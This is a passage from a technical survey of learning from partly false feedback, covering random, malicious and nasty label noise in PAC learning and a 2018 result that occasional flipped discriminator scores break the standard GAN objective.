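# Mostly honest adversaries in machine learning: training on feedback that is true more than half the time

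## Training signals, adversaries and generative adversarial networks

In machine learning, a mostly honest adversary is a party that interferes with a learner's training signal, the information the learner uses to correct itself, but leaves it unchanged more than half the time. Xu, Li and Jegelka (2018) introduced the term in *Robust GANs against Dishonest Adversaries* for an adversary that passes the signal on unchanged with probability above one half and otherwise applies one of finitely many distortions. One half is a natural threshold to test because a yes-or-no signal reversed exactly half the time carries no information about the true answer, while at any lower rate of reversal the true answer is still the more frequent one.

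Their paper concerns generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network learns to produce images or other data using feedback from a second network. Related assumptions are older and more widespread than the term. Learning theorists have studied examples with wrong labels since the 1980s, and researchers who study distributed training, rewards and human preferences also work with signals that are only partly true. These groups rarely use the same terms, and their assumptions often differ slightly.

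### Four questions about a false report

Suppose an engineer on a roof is turning a television aerial without being able to see the screen. An assistant downstairs calls up "better" or "worse", and the engineer uses each call to decide which way to turn the aerial next. One call in five is wrong. If the errors are random, the engineer can try each position three times and go with the majority, which will be wrong about one time in ten. If the assistant is a saboteur who saves the wrong calls for the few positions with good reception, repeating the test will give the same wrong answer. The error rate is the same in both cases, so it is not enough to describe a corrupted signal. A full description, or corruption model, must specify who decides when a report is false, what the adversary sees before acting, what it may send, and what the learner knows about these things.

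*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) distinguishes noise from poisoning by whether chance or the adversary picks the false reports. Under noise, a random draw for each example decides whether the adversary can tamper with it. Under poisoning, the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt, up to a fixed budget. Diochnos analyses both for a learner that chooses the rule with the fewest disagreements with its data. Under noise, this learner can cope with label tampering at any rate below one half, given enough examples and an upper bound on the rate, even if the adversary chooses the labels on the examples it can alter. Under poisoning, a modest budget can do serious damage. In Diochnos's example, the best-fitting rule follows the majority label within each region of the inputs, so wrong labels need only outnumber right ones in the regions under attack.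 An adversary that corrupts one label in ten can therefore make the rule misclassify nearly a fifth of the inputs.

Adversaries also differ in what they know when they corrupt the data. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, compare an adaptive adversary, who sees the data first, with an oblivious one, who does not. In their leading example, the adaptive adversary sees the n data points that were drawn and can change up to a fixed fraction of them. The oblivious adversary replaces the true distribution with one that differs from it by at most that fraction, and the learner draws its n points from the replacement. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, had conjectured that the two are equally dangerous and proved it in special cases. Blanc and Valiant prove that, for all the types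 of corruption in their framework, a procedure that withstands the oblivious adversary will also withstand the adaptive one if it collects more data (in their proof, on the order of the fourth power of the original number of points) and then runs on a random subset of them.

The amount of extra data needed can be large. Blanc and Valiant consider the task of estimating how many different values a source produces, when all of them are equally likely and the adversary may only delete points. If there are m conceivable values, roughly the square root of m samples are enough against oblivious deletion, but adaptive deletion requires roughly m. Their theorem also assumes that the sample comes from a fixed source, so it does not cover a learner whose own moves determine what the next report is about, such as the engineer on the roof.

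An adversary may be required to reverse the label, allowed to choose either label, or allowed to replace the whole example, including the input. Diochnos shows that allowing it to replace the whole example lowers the tolerable rate of corruption from just under one half to roughly the error that the learner is willing to accept. An adversary has more options with a numerical signal than with a label. On a scale from 0 to 1, it can report a score of 0.9 as 0.1, 0.81 or an uninformative 0.5.

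A learner that knows about the corruption can sometimes undo it. Suppose a respondent answers yes-or-no questions and reverses each answer independently with probability 0.2, and 60 per cent of the answers are "yes". The true share of yeses, t, satisfies 0.6 = 0.8t + 0.2(1 − t), so t is two thirds. Someone unaware of the reversals would believe it was 60 per cent. If the reversal rate were one half, the right-hand side would equal 0.5 for every t, so t could not be recovered. Learning algorithms often require an upper bound on the rate of corruption, and Diochnos shows how to estimate one from data when the errors are independent random flips like these. Xu and colleagues do not give their learner such a bound.

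### The generative adversarial network

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) sets up a contest between two neural networks. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator, D, takes a sample x and outputs a number D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x came from the real data rather than from G. The paper compares G to counterfeiters and D to the police, with both sides improving until nobody can tell the counterfeit notes from the genuine ones.

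The "adversarial" in the name refers to this contest, not to tampering. Xu and colleagues point out that the discriminator is in practice closer to a teacher, because the generator has no direct access to the real data and learns about them only through the discriminator. The generator is therefore in the same position as the engineer.

Both networks work on one quantity, which D tries to make large and G tries to make small:

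V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here E stands for an average, over real samples x in the first term and over random inputs z in the second. D does well if it gives high numbers to real samples and low numbers to generated ones. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that such a game is called minimax because its solution involves minimisation over G in an outer loop and maximisation over D in an inner one. The tutorial adds that this version is interesting mostly because it is easy to analyse. Early in training, D can give generated samples values so close to zero that the second term goes flat and G receives almost no gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues suggest training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. They also alternate small updates of the two networks, since optimising D fully at each step would take too much computation.

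For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator has a simple form. Let P_data(x) be the density of the real data at x and P_G(x) the density of the generator's output. Then V is the integral over x of

P_data(x) log D(x) + P_G(x) log(1 − D(x)),

and D can choose its value at each x separately. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives P_data(x)/D(x) = P_G(x)/(1 − D(x)), and so

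D*(x) = P_data(x) / (P_data(x) + P_G(x)).

For example, suppose the real data are tosses of a fair coin and the generator currently produces heads with probability 0.6. The optimal discriminator gives heads a score of 0.5/1.1, about 0.45, and tails 0.5/0.9, about 0.56. Heads look slightly fake, so the generator should produce fewer of them. If someone between the discriminator and the generator replaced each score with one minus itself, heads would score 0.55 and tails 0.44, and the generator would move away from the fair coin. Once the generator matches the data, D* equals one half everywhere and V equals −log 4, about −1.386 in natural logarithms.

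Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generator reaches this point if both networks have enough capacity and D is optimal at every step. They acknowledge that real networks meet neither condition exactly. The analysis of false feedback in the 2018 paper relies on the same idealised conditions.

Xu and colleagues place their adversary on the channel from D to G. The discriminator still receives unaltered real and generated samples, so its optimum remains D*. The generator receives a distorted version of D(x) and, because its training does not account for an adversary, updates on it as if it were the original. The distortion is chosen at random with fixed probabilities. It may depend on D(x) but on nothing else about the sample, and the result must lie between 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues mention a contaminated channel, deliberate interference, and a discriminator that blurs its outputs to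 protect private data as possible causes.

### Three distances between distributions

Substituting D* into V shows what the generator is minimising, but interpreting the result requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Three such measures recur in this literature. A fair coin, P, and a coin, Q, that lands heads with probability 0.6 can illustrate them.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of log(P/Q):

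KL(P‖Q) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

*The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching* (2026) describes KL(P‖Q) as the information lost in approximating P by Q. It can also be read as the average evidence that one toss of the fair coin, P, provides against the theory that the coin is Q. Over a hundred tosses, this adds up to about 2.04, or odds of between seven and eight to one. Reversing the order changes the divergence slightly, since KL(Q‖P) is 0.0201. If P can produce an outcome that Q never produces, KL(P‖Q) is infinite, because one such outcome would rule Q out.

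The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence removes both features. It compares each coin with their average M, which lands heads with probability 0.55:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) ≈ ½ (0.00503 + 0.00509) ≈ 0.0051

M gives some probability to everything that P or Q can produce, so the JS divergence is always finite, and it never exceeds log 2, about 0.693. Goodfellow and colleagues show that with an optimal discriminator, V equals −log 4 + 2 JS(P_data, P_G). Under honest feedback, the generator therefore minimises the JS divergence, which reaches its minimum only when P_G equals P_data. For the two coins, V is about −1.376, which is about 0.01 above its minimum of −log 4.

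Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, here ½ (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) defines it equivalently as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. If one of the two coins is picked with equal probability and tossed once, someone who sees the result can correctly guess which coin it was 55 per cent of the time, which is 50 per cent plus half the TV. Blanc and Valiant use TV to limit their oblivious adversary.

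More extreme coins bring out the differences. All values use natural logarithms.

| Probability of heads, P and Q | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) | JS | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.0204 | 0.0201 | 0.0051 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 and 1 | infinite | 0.693 | 0.216 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 1 | infinite | infinite | 0.693 | 1 |

If the KL divergence is small, TV must be small too. *Investigation of Alternative Measures for Mutual Information (2022)* gives the bound TV ≤ √(KL/2), which is 0.101 for the first pair of coins, whose true TV is 0.1. But a small TV does not guarantee a small KL divergence. If P lands on its edge once in a million tosses and Q never does, but the two otherwise behave almost alike, TV is about one in a million and KL(P‖Q) is infinite. A difference that would almost never be observed can therefore have an unlimited effect on an objective that contains a KL term.

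The bounded measures have their own weakness, because they can stay constant as two distributions get closer. Arjovsky and colleagues consider two distributions, each spread evenly along one of two parallel lines. Unless the lines coincide, TV is 1, JS is log 2 and KL is infinite, however close the lines are, so none of the three can show that a generator is improving. (Their printed formula for JS omits the two factors of one half, though their value of log 2 requires them.) They propose training on the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

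### Honest majorities and semi-honest parties

The cryptographic term "honest majority" sounds close to "mostly honest" but refers to a property of a group. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) describes n parties who compute something together, t of whom are corrupt. An honest majority means t < n/2, and the stronger assumption of a two-thirds majority means t < n/3. The other parties behave honestly throughout.

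Suppose the engineer on the roof has ten assistants, six who always tell the truth and four who always lie. The engineer can follow the majority and be right on every round of calls, including the first. With a single assistant who tells the truth six times in ten, the engineer can only reduce the error by asking about the same position repeatedly, and even after 101 independent calls the majority will be wrong about 2% of the time. If the reception drifts in the meantime, the calls no longer describe the same conditions. Work on distributed training usually starts from a group, often one with Byzantine participants, who may send anything at any time. A standard GAN has only one discriminator, so there is no majority to follow.

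A semi-honest party, also called honest-but-curious, follows the protocol but tries to learn more from the messages than it should. It threatens secrecy but never sends a false report. Woodcock and colleagues use "malicious" for parties who may deviate from the protocol in any way. A mostly honest adversary is closer to malicious because it falsifies messages, although chance limits how often it can do so and it can only use falsifications from a fixed list.

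## 1985 to 2002: random errors and chosen errors in learning theory

In 1985, Leslie Valiant added errors to a model of learning that he had proposed the year before. In that model, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a learner must work out an unknown yes-or-no rule, the target, from examples. Each example is a random input with its correct label. The target belongs to a known class of rules. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must output a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same source.

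Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, give the example of a customs official who has to learn to recognise smugglers on sight. During training, the official searches every traveller to find out who is smuggling. An official who wants a rule that is right 80 per cent of the time, and wants to be 98 per cent sure of getting one, sets ε to 0.2 and δ to 0.02. If the searches never go wrong and there are N candidate rules, (1/ε) ln(N/δ) examples are enough, and the official can adopt any rule that fits them all. A rule with an error above ε fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits m of them with probability below e^(−εm). At this sample size, that bound is δ/N for each bad rule, so the probability that any bad rule fits every example is at most δ. With 1,000 candidate rules, the official needs 55 travellers. But a single mistaken search can leave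 no rule that fits every example, in which case the official has no rule to adopt.

### Malicious noise

In Valiant's 1985 model, a biased coin decides who supplies each example. With probability 1 − η the learner gets an honest one, and with probability η an adversary supplies any input it likes with any label. Kearns and Li worked out the model's limits in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. Their adversary knows the target, the input distribution and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. It cannot foresee future coin tosses, but they note that their results would still hold if it could. The only thing the learner knows about η is an upper bound below one half.

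Valiant suspected that learning under these conditions would be feasible only at very low error rates. Kearns and Li confirmed this by showing how the adversary can make two different targets produce identical data.

Suppose that one traveller in ten carries a violin case. The official knows how to classify everyone else, but must choose between two rules for the violinists, that all of them are smugglers or that none are. The adversary controls one report in eleven, and the other ten are true. Out of 1,100 reports, about 1,000 are honest, and 100 of these concern violinists. If violinists are smugglers, the adversary uses its 100 reports to invent innocent violinists. If they are innocent, it invents 100 guilty ones. In both cases the official sees 900 other travellers, 100 guilty violinists and 100 innocent ones, and more data would only multiply these numbers. Whichever rule the official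 picks, if the other is correct, the official is wrong about every violinist, and so about a tenth of all travellers.

The general calculation is short. If the disputed inputs make up a fraction ε of honest examples, they arrive with correct labels at a rate of (1 − η)ε. The adversary can send them with wrong labels at a rate of η. The two rates balance when η = (1 − η)ε, which is the same as η = ε/(1 + ε). An adversary with a higher rate can create the same balance by sending honest examples part of the time. Once η reaches ε/(1 + ε), then, no learner can guarantee an accuracy of 1 − ε, however much data or computing time it has. Solving for ε gives the error floor, the error that remains with unlimited data:

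ε = η/(1 − η)

The floor on the error rate is 0.11 at η = 0.1 and 0.25 at η = 0.2. At η = 1/3, when two reports in three are true, it is 0.5, which is no better than guessing. An honesty probability above one half is therefore not enough to guarantee better than guessing under malicious noise.

In Kearns and Li's own proof, the learner can ask for positive and negative examples separately, and the adversary balances both streams. The proof requires two rules in the class and four inputs: one that both rules accept, one that both reject, and, for each rule, one that only it accepts. All the classes they study meet this weak condition. They also require the learner to succeed on every distribution of inputs, so the adversary can exploit one that makes learning difficult.

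The floor cannot be any higher, because a learner can reach it by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. The target rule disagrees with at most the adversary's share of the data, η, so the chosen rule does too. The chosen rule's mistakes on honest examples make up a share of the data equal to (1 − η) times its error. This share cannot exceed η, so the error is at most η/(1 − η), apart from sampling variation.

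Getting close to the floor takes many examples. *Sample Efficient Strategies for Learning in the Presence of Noise* (Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 1999) proves that when the noise rate η is Δ below ε/(1 + ε), the learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, up to logarithmic factors, where d measures the richness of the class of rules. For 90 per cent accuracy (ε = 0.1), the limit on η is about 0.091. Raising η from 0.08 to 0.09 makes Δ twelve times smaller and the first term 144 times larger.

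Computing time is a separate obstacle, since finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take impractically long. Kearns and Li also give a general way to adapt an efficient learner that needs m clean examples so that it tolerates malicious noise at a rate of the order of (log m)/m. The adapted learner runs on many batches of m examples. At η = (ln m)/m, which is about 0.7 per cent for m = 1,000, a batch is free of errors with probability about 1/m. If the number of batches is several times m, at least one is probably clean, and the learner can test the resulting rules on further data.

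### Random classification noise

Angluin and Laird studied a milder kind of error, which occurs at random rather than being chosen by an adversary. The inputs are always genuine, but each label is independently reversed with probability η. The learner knows that the errors are of this kind and starts with an upper bound on η that is below one half.

Majority voting works against such errors, as it did for the engineer with 101 calls, each true with probability 0.6. The number of true calls averages 60.6, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. The majority is wrong when 50 or fewer calls are true. That is about two standard deviations below the average, so it happens only about 2 per cent of the time. With 1,001 calls, the probability of a wrong majority is less than one in a billion.

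If each report is true with probability 0.51, the majority of 101 reports is wrong 42 per cent of the time, and reducing this to 2 per cent takes about 10,500 reports. At exactly 0.5, collecting more reports doesn't help, because every sequence of reports is equally likely whichever answer is true. Below 0.5, the reports become informative again, but they point to the opposite of the target.

A customs official rarely meets the same traveller 101 times, but can pool evidence from different travellers by choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements. Consider a rule that is wrong on a fraction d of the inputs. It disagrees with a report if the rule is wrong and the report true, or if the rule is right and the report false. Its disagreement rate is therefore

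d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The target has d = 0 and disagrees with the reports at the rate η. As long as η is below one half, every rule with a positive error disagrees with them more often than the target does. At η = 0.1, a rule that is wrong about 20 per cent of travellers disagrees with 26 per cent of reports, compared with 10 per cent for the target. At η = 0.4, the figures are 44 and 40 per cent. At η = 0.5, every rule disagrees with half the reports.

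To find an acceptable rule, the official needs enough examples to detect a gap of ε(1 − 2η). Angluin and Laird ask for a sample large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no disagreement rate strays by half the gap in the direction that would let a bad rule beat the target. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, then gives a sufficient number of examples:

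m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

Here η is the upper bound that the learner knows. The factor 1/(1 − 2η)² is about 1.56 at η = 0.1 and 25 at η = 0.4. With 1,000 candidate rules and the official's ε and δ, the formula gives about 900 travellers at η = 0.1 and 14,400 at η = 0.4. The bound is loose. Even at η = 0 it gives 576, compared with 55 for the error-free method, because it grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Angluin and Laird mention that Laird had found a bound without this defect.

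The learner does not need an upper bound on η in advance. The lowest disagreement rate in the class is an estimate of η, because the target disagrees with the reports at rate η and no rule is expected to do better. Angluin and Laird's procedure starts with 1/4 as the guessed bound, then tries 3/8, 7/16 and so on, halving the distance to one half each time. It takes a larger sample at each step and stops when the lowest observed disagreement rate is safely below the current guess.

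These results depend on the error rate being the same for every input. Angluin and Laird give an example with two inputs, a and b, that make up 10 and 90 per cent of the data. The true label of both is positive. Reports about a are false with probability 0.6 and reports about b with probability 0.48, so the average error rate is 0.492, just below one half. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2 per cent of the reports, but a rule that wrongly rejects a disagrees with only 47.2 per cent, so given enough data the learner will choose the wrong rule. Reports can be true more than half the time overall but false more than half the time about particular inputs, and more data will not correct this.

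The tolerance for random errors also depends on seeing both positive and negative examples. Kearns and Li consider a learner that asks only for positive examples and knows only an upper bound on the noise rate. Some of the examples it receives are mislabelled negatives, drawn from the natural distribution of negatives. That distribution may be concentrated on the one input that causes confusion, in which case random errors do the same damage as an adversary. The tolerable rate therefore drops from just under one half to below ε/(1 + ε).

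Finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples can be computationally hard even under random noise. Angluin and Laird show that the problem is NP-complete for rules as simple as "all of these features must be present", so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. They avoid the problem for a large class of logical formulas by testing the parts of a formula separately. Kearns's *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* generalises the approach to any method that uses its examples only to estimate probabilities. Random flips shift these estimates predictably, so the learner can reverse the shift, as with the respondent who reversed one answer in five. The standard exception is rules that depend on whether a certain group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. An efficient method can learn them from clean examples, but it cannot work from such estimates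 alone.

The flipping adversary in the 2018 work on generative adversarial networks closely resembles random classification noise. It reverses scores between 0 and 1 instead of labels, also independently at random, and this shrinks the symmetric objectives in that work by the same factor of 1 − 2p. The other distortions available to a mostly honest adversary have no counterpart in Angluin and Laird's model.

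### Nasty noise

In *PAC learning with nasty noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) let the adversary choose which examples to corrupt. The adversary sees a complete, clean sample and knows the target, the distribution and the learning algorithm. It then replaces a fraction of the examples, which it chooses, with arbitrary ones. The learner knows that examples may have been replaced, but not which ones. In the standard definition, the number of replacements varies as if each example were replaced independently with probability η, so the adversary corrupts the same number of examples on average as under malicious noise.

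A nasty adversary has an advantage because it can choose which honest examples to remove. Suppose that one traveller in five carries a violin case, that violinists are smugglers, and that η is 0.1. Out of 1,000 clean examples, 200 describe guilty violinists. A nasty adversary replaces 100 of these with examples of innocent violinists, which leaves 100 of each. If violinists are innocent, it does the reverse and produces the same data. The official cannot tell the two targets apart, and will be wrong about a fifth of all travellers under one of them. A malicious adversary with the same η could balance the reports only if violinists made up at most a ninth of the travellers, because it cannot choose to replace the honest reports about them.

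In general, the error floor under nasty noise is 2η, so an adversary that corrupts a quarter of the sample can reduce the learner to guessing. Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements again reaches the floor. The chosen rule disagrees with at most a fraction η of the corrupted sample, which differs from the clean sample in a fraction η of its examples, so the rule is wrong on at most a fraction 2η of the clean sample.

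An adversary can increase a learner's error even without false labels. In p-tampering, a model from 2017, the adversary controls a random share of the examples but has to label them correctly. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, study an adversary that sees a clean sample and can only add correctly labelled examples to it. By adding as many examples as the clean sample contains, this adversary can make an algorithm that is close to optimal on clean data err a quarter of the time on a very simple class of rules. The algorithm's guarantee assumes that the examples are interchangeable, and the additions break this assumption. The simpler strategy of choosing a rule that agrees with every example keeps its usual guarantee, because the target rule still agrees with all of them.

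### When nasty noise is harder than malicious noise

If computing time is unlimited, nasty noise is only modestly harder than malicious noise, since their error floors, 2η and η/(1 − η), differ by less than a factor of two. For efficient algorithms, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) find in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that the difference depends on whether the learner has to cope with every distribution of the inputs or only one fixed distribution.

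Nasty noise is essentially no harder than malicious noise for learners that must work on every distribution. Blanc and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm learns a class with error ε under malicious noise at rate η, then an efficient algorithm also learns it under nasty noise at the same rate, with error at most 1.01(ε(1 − η) + η). The factor of 1.01 can be any constant above 1. At η = 0.1, a learner with error at the malicious-noise floor of 0.111 can be converted into one with error of about 0.2, the nasty-noise floor.

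The proof handles a nasty adversary's two advantages separately. Removing honest examples has the same effect as changing the input distribution, which a learner that works for every distribution already handles. Blanc and Valiant's result on adaptive adversaries covers the adversary's ability to see the whole sample before acting. The learner must still be made reliable. With clean data, the usual method is to split the sample, train on each part and use a held-out part to pick the best result. Blanc and colleagues show that this method can fail against a nasty adversary, which sees all the parts at once and can corrupt them in a coordinated way. They construct another method that works.

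For a fixed distribution, nasty noise can be much harder to handle than malicious noise. Blanc and colleagues consider the case where all inputs are equally likely. They prove that for any ratio r, however large, there is a class of rules and a noise rate η such that an efficient algorithm learns the class to high accuracy under malicious noise at rate η, but no efficient algorithm reaches even 51 per cent accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography relies on the same unproved assumption.

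Each rule in their class contains a secret key. Some of the inputs have labels that spell out a coded version of the key, with each bit repeated many times. The labels of the remaining inputs look like coin tosses to anyone who does not have the key. A malicious adversary cannot remove the correct labels for a particular bit. It can add labels that contradict them, but the learner can then tell that the bit is unreliable. The code lets the learner treat such bits as missing, work out a short list of possible keys, and test each one on the remaining inputs. A nasty adversary, by contrast, can change all the ones in the coded key to zeros, because every coded key contains only a few. The learner then sees the same string of zeros whatever the key is, and has no efficient way to predict the other labels.

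The separation also depends on the learner making use of contradictory examples. Blanc and colleagues define algorithms that ignore contradictions, meaning that their output stays the same if someone adds an input to the sample twice, once with each label. If an efficient algorithm of this kind succeeds under malicious noise at rate η on a fixed distribution, an efficient algorithm also succeeds under nasty noise at rate cη, for any constant c below one half. To reverse an honest report given to such an algorithm, a malicious adversary needs two false reports, one to cancel it and one to replace it, while a nasty adversary needs only one. If one-way functions exist, this factor of two is unavoidable. Blanc and colleagues call the class behind their large separation artificial, and whether any natural class behaves the same way is an open question.

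### Rules that toss coins

The floors of η/(1 − η) and 2η apply to learners that output a deterministic rule, which always gives the same answer for the same input. An official who tosses a coin for each violinist will be wrong about half of them under either target, so the error in the malicious example is 5 per cent instead of 10. Kearns and Li say their results also hold for randomised rules, but the violinist example shows that their error floor does not.

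Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that randomised rules cannot reduce the malicious floor by more than half. They achieved the full reduction only with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs. With a sample of reasonable size, they reached six sevenths of the deterministic floor. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives an algorithm that approaches the halved floor, ½ · η/(1 − η), using a number of examples proportional to the richness of the class. Substituting this value for ε in ε(1 − η) + η gives 1.5η for nasty noise, and Blanc proves that no learner can do better without knowing the distribution of the inputs. A learner that knows the distribution, or has a trustworthy sample of unlabelled inputs, can get down to η.

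The table gives the lowest error that each type of rule can guarantee for every distribution, with unlimited data.

| Noise rate η | Random flips | Malicious, deterministic | Malicious, randomised | Nasty, deterministic | Nasty, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.5 |

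A deterministic rule can do worse than 0.5 because it must give a single answer on a disputed input that may account for most of the distribution. With randomised rules, the malicious floor reaches 0.5 only at η = 1/2. A learner that receives honest examples more than half the time can therefore always do better than guessing under malicious noise, but it cannot eliminate its errors.

Blanc also notes that the deterministic floors depend on a single input, such as the violin case, that recurs often. If every input is rare, the learner can toss the coin for each one in advance and keep the result, which gives a deterministic rule with nearly the same error as the randomised one.

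## 2018: why rare false feedback breaks the standard GAN

The flipping adversary makes almost the same kind of error as Angluin and Laird's random noise, which a learner can overcome at any error rate below one half. But Xu and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, this adversary defeats the standard GAN at any error rate above zero.

They released their paper as a preprint in February 2018 and revised it later. Some later work dates it to 2019, including *Resilience of GANs against Adversarial Attacks* (Rudavskyy and Miri, 2022), which cites it under its original title as a workshop paper from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). According to the workshop's page, ICML's *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* (2019), the three authors presented a poster there on 14 June 2019 under a different title, "Exploring the Robustness of GANs to Internal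 Perturbations", and the workshop had no official proceedings.

Much of the robustness research at the time dealt with altered inputs, such as an image with a few changed pixels that a trained classifier then mislabels. Xu and colleagues studied interference during training, on the channel between a GAN's two networks. The causes they suggest include a contaminated channel and deliberate interference, which are unwelcome to both sides. Another suggested cause is privacy, in which case whoever runs the discriminator would distort the scores on purpose and could in principle give the generator the distortion rate.

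The problem also differs from learning with bad data, because only the generator's feedback is false in Xu and colleagues' set-up. In *Robustness of conditional GANs to noisy labels*, Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues (2018) study GANs that learn from examples with randomly corrupted labels. When they know the error distribution, they also corrupt the labels of generated samples before the discriminator sees them, which forces the generator to get the true labels right.

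### The flipping adversary

The simplest mostly honest adversary has one distortion. It turns the discriminator's score D(x) into

Φ(D(x)) = 1 − D(x) with probability p, and D(x) with probability 1 − p.

The discriminator still maximises V(D, G), but the generator now minimises V(Φ(D), G). In *Robustness in GANs and in Black-box Optimization*, slides for a talk on the work, Jegelka sets p below 0.5 and specifies that the generator has no information about which feedback is honest.

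A flip changes the score and also reverses its gradient, which is how the score would change if the sample changed slightly. The generator learns from this gradient, which passes back through the adversary in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Suppose a generated image scores 0.3 and sharper edges would raise its score. After a flip, the generator receives a score of 0.7, and sharper edges appear to lower it.

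### Lemma 1

Averaged over the adversary's random choices, the generator's objective is

(1 − p){E_data[log D] + E_G[log(1 − D)]} + p{E_data[log(1 − D)] + E_G[log D]},

where E_data is an average over real samples and E_G an average over generated ones. The first pair of braces contains the honest objective, V. The second contains the same objective with every score reversed.

Xu and colleagues' Lemma 1 gives the value of this expression when the discriminator is optimal. Let P be the density of the real data and Q the density of the generator's output. The optimal discriminator has D = P/(P + Q) and 1 − D = Q/(P + Q), so the ratio of 1 − D to D is Q/P. Reversing the score of a real sample replaces log D with log(1 − D), which adds log(Q/P). The average of log(Q/P) over real samples is −KL(P‖Q). Reversing the score of a generated sample adds log(P/Q), and the average of that over generated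 samples is −KL(Q‖P). With honest feedback the objective equals 2 JS(P, Q) − log 4, so with flips it becomes

2 JS(P, Q) − log 4 − p[KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)].

The JS term penalises the generator for differing from the data, while the two KL terms reward it for the same thing. The penalty, 2 JS, never exceeds log 4, or about 1.386, but the reward has no upper limit. At p = 0.1, any generator whose two KL divergences add up to more than 13.9 achieves a lower value than a perfect generator. At p = 0.000001, the sum has to exceed 1.39 million, but the divergences can be infinite, so the minimum is minus infinity for every p above zero. Xu and colleagues give an example of a generator that reaches this minimum by putting all its probability on a single point. They conclude that the optimal generator can be arbitrarily far from the data in KL divergence.

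Random flips do much less harm in Angluin and Laird's model because each false label adds only one disagreement to the count. The standard GAN uses the logarithm of a score, which can be arbitrarily negative, so a single reversed score can outweigh any number of unreversed ones.

However, an otherwise perfect generator can have infinite KL divergence just because it leaves out a single rare outcome, such as the coin landing on its edge. Lemma 1 proves that the true distribution is no longer the optimum, but the new optima include both nearly perfect generators and completely collapsed ones.

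### The objective around a fair coin

The lemma concerns the lowest value of the objective. The following calculations, which are not Xu and colleagues' own, explore the rest of it.

When Q is close to P, all the divergences in the formula are approximately multiples of the chi-squared distance, χ², which is the integral of (Q − P)²/P. JS is about χ²/8 and each KL divergence about χ²/2. Moving a short way from the truth therefore changes the objective by about

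(1/4 − p) χ².

The truth remains a local minimum if p is below 1/4, so a generator close to it does worse if it moves slightly further away. Above 1/4, the truth becomes a local maximum.

Suppose the real data are tosses of a fair coin and the generator produces heads with probability q. The table gives the value of the objective minus its value at q = 0.5. A negative number means the generator does better than a perfect one.

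| q | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.010 | 0.006 | −0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.195 | 0.116 | −0.060 |
| 0.99 | 0.364 | 0.161 | −0.289 |
| 0.999 | 0.390 | 0.080 | −0.609 |
| 1 − 10⁻⁶ | 0.362 | −0.26 | −1.64 |

At p = 0.1, the objective rises as the generator moves away from the fair coin, peaks at about 0.17 when q is 0.98, and then falls. It drops below its value at the fair coin only when the generator produces tails less than about once in 5,400 tosses. A generator that started at q = 0.9 and took small steps that lowered the objective would return to the fair coin without reaching the lower values beyond the peak.

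At p = 0.01, a generator would do better than a perfect one only if it produced tails less than once in 10³⁷ tosses. The lemma still holds, but a practical algorithm would be unlikely to find such a generator by chance. At p = 0.3, any move away from a fair coin lowers the objective and so helps the generator, even though seven in ten reports are true.

### What a training step follows

Standard GAN training does not exactly perform gradient descent on this objective. Each generator step treats the discriminator as fixed, whereas Lemma 1 assumes that the discriminator readjusts whenever the generator changes. With honest feedback, both approaches give the same direction because the discriminator is already at the maximum of V, so a tiny adjustment to it makes no difference to V. Under false feedback, the generator minimises something other than what the discriminator maximises, and the two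 directions can be opposite.

Consider a single generated sample with score D. A true report gives it a loss of log(1 − D) and a flipped report gives it log D, so its average loss is

(1 − p) log(1 − D) + p log D.

The slope of this loss with respect to D is

(p − D) / (D(1 − D)).

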